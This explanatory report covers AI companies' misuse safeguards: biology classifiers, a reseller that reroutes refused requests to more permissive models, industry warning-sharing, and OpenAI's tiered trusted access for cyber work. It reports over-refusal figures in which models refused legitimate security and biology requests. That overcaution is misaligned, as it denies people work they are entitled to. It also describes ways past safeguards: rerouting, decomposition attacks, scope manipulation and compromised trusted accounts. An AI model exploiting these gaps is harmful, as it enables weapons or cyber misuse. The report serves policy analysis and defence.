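Anthropic also doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* also notes that Anthropic can't be certain of the work's ultimate purpose.

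### What the classifier stopped and what investigators had to find

The classifier blocked Claude from helping the applicant with the grant proposal and alerted Anthropic's staff. It didn't need information about the applicant's identity or intentions, because the constitution covered the content itself.

In another of the report's biology cases, the classifiers protecting stronger models limited a researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with these two models over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that their help was mostly clerical, although it is judging the harm done by its own product.

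The classifier didn't stop a customer of a different reseller, who had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposal explicitly aimed to weaken a virus, which the classifier doesn't block, but the same knowledge could help someone trying to strengthen one. Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to keep novices from making known biological weapons, so experts doing new research can ask for a great deal of help without requesting blocked content.

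Only an investigation of the accounts could show that the blocked application was connected to a platform with dozens of users, that its developers were hiding those users' locations, and that the same operator had returned under other names. This evidence was spread across accounts and weeks of activity, so an exchange classifier could not find it by reading a request and its answer together.

Investigators also need records, and the zero-retention service left them much less to examine. Anthropic now keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, and acknowledges that this hurts its relations with customers.

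Blocking and logging can fail together. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biology classifiers didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking, along with the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review.

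Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 it flagged as high risk that didn't come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Red-teaming results apply only to traffic that passes through the classifiers, and for eleven months some of Anthropic's traffic did not pass through them.

### When another model answers the refused request

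Each company's refusals protect the public less when a user can try several companies. If $n$ models each answer a prohibited request with probability $a$, independently of one another, the chance that at least one answers is

$$1 - (1-a)^n$$

If five models each answer 5% of the time, the chance that at least one will answer is about 23%. A platform can do better by identifying the most permissive model and sending requests directly to it.

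Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to another model, Opus 5, which Anthropic chose because it can help less with dangerous biology. The reseller's developers instead chose replacements that refused less. How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on how much worse the replacement is at the task. Anthropic didn't name the competitor's model or report its answers, so outsiders can't tell how much the researchers lost when Claude refused.

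Rerouting also removes Anthropic's warning. Its investigation started because a prohibited request reached Claude and set off the classifier. Once the platform sends such requests elsewhere from the start, the classifier has nothing to detect, though Claude may still receive the harmless parts of the same project, such as editing a report or fixing the platform's code.

The company that runs the other model receives the biology question but may not know that the platform sent it there to avoid a refusal, or that Anthropic has banned the operator. A partner that keeps no data can't review past traffic. Even if each provider monitors its own traffic well, none can see the whole project. The people running the platform can best see it, and they profit from the arrangement.

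### Sharing warnings between companies

The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI companies work on safety. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, capabilities of concern, and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* describes the agreement as voluntary and says that it covers biological and advanced cyber risks, among others. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), confirmed in testimony to the US Congress that members have a private channel for threat intelligence.

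Because the channel is private, outsiders can't easily check how well it works. Anthropic says it shared its findings about the reseller with the affected companies, but doesn't say whether it used the Forum to do so or what those companies did next. The operator quickly returned, so the response as a whole didn't keep the platform away from Claude, though the warning may have helped the other companies.

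Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information through the Forum about Chinese competitors that use their models' outputs to gain an edge. Companies have a commercial reason to report copying, but warning a rival about a dangerous customer mainly benefits the public, so a voluntary arrangement may produce fewer such warnings.

Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues in an issue brief that information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that a mechanism that combines them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. The reseller case involved something like all three. The competitor needed technical details quickly to find the platform's traffic, governments needed to know that a military institute might be involved, and someone had to shut down the relays.

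In June 2026, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

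Anthropic also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so the government can test them. A common scale would help a company decide which warning to deal with first, but it wouldn't cover the reseller's fallback well, because sending a refused question to another company isn't a jailbreak of the model that refused.

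A useful warning also has to work after an operator changes accounts. This operator returned within days under new identities, so names and email addresses were of little use. The relay network or the way the platform tests for refusals might remain recognisable for longer. But the Forum's agreement binds only its members, and no warning can stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own computers.

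Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it had sent the names of everyone involved to other companies, and they had closed the accounts without checking, many honest scientists could have lost access to every leading model. A company that receives a warning can reduce this risk by reviewing its own records, if it has kept them, before it bans anyone.

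## Checking who the user is when purpose cannot be seen

A model that can't tell a security tester from an intruder can give both the same limited help. Its provider can also check who the user is and offer more help to people it trusts. OpenAI does both. Since February 2026 it has run a scheme that gives verified security workers more help with hacking, and in September it used the scheme to control access to the cyber abilities of a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

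### Limiting the answer instead of judging the person

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions. Earlier safety training taught a model to either help fully or refuse, based largely on what the user seemed to intend. The new method rewards the model for being as useful as it can while limiting the harm its answer could enable.

The reward therefore has to take account of both helpfulness and safety. A simple way to combine them is to multiply a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, each between 0 and 1:

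$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a user asks about a suspected flaw in a website's login page. With invented scores, three possible answers compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working attack on the page | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An explanation of the flaw and how to repair it | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness cannot make up for a completely unsafe answer. The formula also has no term for the user's intent, so falsely claiming to be running a security test doesn't help a user unless the claim influences the scores. The drawback is that a real tester who needs the working attack gets the same explanation as everyone else.

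OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.970 for answering dual-use biology requests safely, compared with 0.911 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for not refusing harmless biology requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. If these scores are simple rates, wrong refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

SecureBio, the non-profit that also helped test gpt-oss, found the same pattern with Astra's safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Neither test isolates the effect of safe completions, since OpenAI changed other parts of the training too, but both suggest that the trade-off between safety and over-refusal remains.

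The name of the measure can also be misleading. OpenAI counts any response its rules don't forbid as a safe completion, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

### When the output is an action

A written answer can leave out the dangerous details and still be useful. It's harder to make a payment or delete a database in a limited way. An agent has some intermediate options, such as drafting an email without sending it or testing a flaw on a private copy of the software, but only if its tools allow them.

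OpenAI has extended the method to agents. It trains Astra in simulated environments, some based on real use, to act safely as well as answer safely. Its agent tests score the agent's actions as well as its final message. OpenAI reports that, in these tests, Astra is better than its predecessor at recognising harmful requests and avoiding harmful actions.

This should work best when one action is clearly dangerous. It gives less protection against a decomposition attack, because each step can score as safe while the whole sequence does damage. OpenAI's own list of threats includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools. Limiting each output therefore doesn't replace monitoring the sequence.

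### From a pilot to Daybreak

Limited answers also leave out what some security workers need. To persuade a company to repair a flaw, a researcher may have to prove that an attacker could use it, and the proof can look much like an attack.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI started a pilot for these users, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity to get past some of the restrictions, and teams that wanted more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. Under the rules, verified users still couldn't steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

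In April OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest level gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted objective checks, such as proof of identity, to settle most cases. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

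By August the scheme was part of a larger programme called Daybreak, with two levels, Blue and Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass an identity check that includes government ID. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential that stays inside a physical device. Members without one go back to standard access.

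Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Although OpenAI prefers wide access, it initially decided centrally who could use Astra for the most advanced cyber work, limiting it to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies in the trusted-access scheme, but OpenAI wouldn't name the companies.

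The wider release began on 3 September with a limited set of Daybreak organisations. ChatGPT subscribers and developers were to follow within days, with the ordinary cyber safeguards. On 5 November OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws, which it offers through Red.

These releases leave four levels of access:

| Level | Who has it | What the user gets |
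|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk | Astra with stricter refusals, covering most dual-use security work |
| Standard | Other users | Ordinary refusals, and monitors that block riskier dual-use help |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations doing defensive work | General models with fewer blocks, for tasks such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking repairs |
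| Daybreak Red | Approved people and organisations doing advanced research or testing | Specialised models that refuse less and can develop exploits |

### What approval unlocks

The standard version of Astra has several layers of protection against advanced cyber requests. The model itself refuses many of them. A fast classifier also checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. For people outside the scheme, the blocks cover large automated searches for vulnerabilities and work that chains several exploits.

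Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial prompts, and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI had designed the prompts to get past earlier models, so the comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. The figures also exclude the classifiers and don't reflect ordinary use.

Astra completes far more of some kinds of work with Blue than with standard access. In OpenAI's tests, its completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% on requests to create a demonstration exploit, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on red-teaming. With Blue, it completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

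Blue unlocks almost none of the most advanced requests. Astra with Blue completed 3.5% of a set that included bypassing logins and chaining exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports 2.0% on this test for Sol with Blue and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Red. The check for Red therefore matters far more than the check for Blue. OpenAI says it uses identity verification, legal declarations and limits on approved use, but it has published little about how it decides who qualifies for Red.

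### What stays monitored

In August OpenAI described Blue as removing the guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests. The Astra system card describes trusted access more cautiously, as allowing some dual-use help while keeping the monitoring and forbidding the most dangerous kinds of assistance.

When an account looks risky, OpenAI can respond in stages, by monitoring the account more closely, imposing stricter refusals, asking the user to apply for trusted access, or suspending the account. Asking the user to apply gives an honest professional a way to continue. A company that serves many people through one account can also attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest. This works only if the company labels its users honestly, and a reseller that hides its users has no reason to do so.

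Some arrangements also limit what OpenAI can see. In April it warned that it might restrict permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't retain, and for those who reach its models through other companies' platforms.

Astra has another monitor, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause work that goes beyond what the user asked for. This can help when planted text redirects the agent. It isn't designed to catch a dishonest user, because an agent following their instructions is doing what the user asked.

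### Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google now also put their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate levels of access. As with OpenAI's similar approach, one customer can use abilities that are blocked for another.

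When Fable 5 blocks a biology request, Anthropic passes it to the weaker Opus 5 without requiring proof of identity. An honest user gets some help immediately, and a dishonest user who jailbreaks Opus 5 gets only what that model can do. By contrast, OpenAI's stricter setting for risky accounts still relies on Astra's refusals, so a successful jailbreak could give the user Astra's full ability.

As cheaper models improve, a company that relies on this approach will have to keep checking that its fallback model is still weak enough. For the software flaws that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify, switching models would already achieve little, since according to Anthropic, weaker models could find them too.

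### Security workers who are refused

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Hugging Face and OALABS both ran into such refusals while investigating intrusions.

OpenAI's tests of Blue give some idea of the scale. OpenAI says demonstration exploits are useful for defense because they let a security team confirm which flaws are urgent. Standard Astra failed to complete 97.6% of the test requests, which may all have been legitimate. Lack of ability can't explain most of those failures, since the same model completed 92% with Blue. But the test covers only a sensitive category of requests, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary security worker is refused in a typical week.

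Even approved users can be refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model offered through Red, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and researchers complained of persistent refusals. OpenAI trained the model's successor partly in response.

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their systems.

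Access to AI models can help cyber defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's cyber-response team used the company's models to help find six flaws in widely used router software. The manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks that the team had already observed. The EU's cyber agency found four flaws in software used by EU institutions, and all four have been fixed. OpenAI sells the models and chose these examples, so they don't show how often access helps.

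### What an identity check establishes

The best argument for verification is that it replaces a story, like the one the GTG-1002 operators told, with a fact the provider can check. A government ID is hard to fake and makes the user accountable. A banned person can't return just by choosing a new email address. If the provider allows each verified person only one account, attackers will also find it harder to split an attack among many accounts.

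But an ID establishes a user's name, not their job or purpose. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, who runs technology at a robotics start-up and follows security as a hobby, joined Blue. Justicz said he had uploaded only a photo of his driving licence. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, he then took two hours to find a severe flaw that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system.

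Justicz reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it. A strict requirement for professional credentials might have excluded him and left the flaw open. But someone with the same licence and worse intentions could have kept the discovery secret or sold it.

Criminals can also take over the accounts of people who passed the check. If a scheme has 5,000 members and attackers compromise one account in 1,000 each year, they will gain about five trusted accounts a year, each with the privileges of a real defender. Passkeys should lower that number because, unlike passwords, they can't be stolen by tricking someone into typing them. They don't help if the attacker controls a computer where the member is already logged in, or if the member lends out the device.

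An employee of a genuine security firm can pass every check without stealing an identity, then attack a system that no client has asked the firm to test. The threats OpenAI plans for include both compromised identities and work outside an approved scope, so approved users still need monitoring.

Limiting what the agent can reach addresses part of this problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes a new testing product that confines its agents to defined applications and runs them in isolated environments. GPT-6 Cyber is also trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. These limits should prevent an honest test from spreading to the wrong system. But if a dishonest member can define the scope, they can include their victims' systems, and the limits will allow the agent to attack them.

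Verification can shut out defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI restricts access in places it considers high-risk, which also affects honest people who live there. Cost is another barrier. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This could help a small water company that can't afford a security team. It also helps OpenAI win customers in a market that, according to Fortune, the company regards as a critical source of revenue.

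A company that controls access can also change the terms later. Justicz believed that OpenAI had recently weakened Blue's ability to find vulnerabilities. This was one user's impression, not a measurement, and OpenAI's high completion rates date from September, two months before his comments appeared. Still, a defender who builds a process around Blue has no guarantee that it will keep working the same way.

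Some security professionals object more fundamentally that they have to apply for permission, while attackers can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and avoid identity checks altogether. How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind Astra. Requiring ID for a task that an open model without refusals can already do mostly inconveniences honest users, but if only Astra can do the task, the check denies attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere.

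OpenAI doesn't expect that advantage to last. When it launched the pilot in February, it predicted that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and argued for giving defenders its own first. On that reasoning, the scheme is useful if defenders repair flaws before attackers get comparable tools. Defenders would lose some of that time if OpenAI admitted them too slowly, but careless admission would give some attackers the tools early. In November, according to Fernholz, OpenAI said that still only thousands of professionals were participating.
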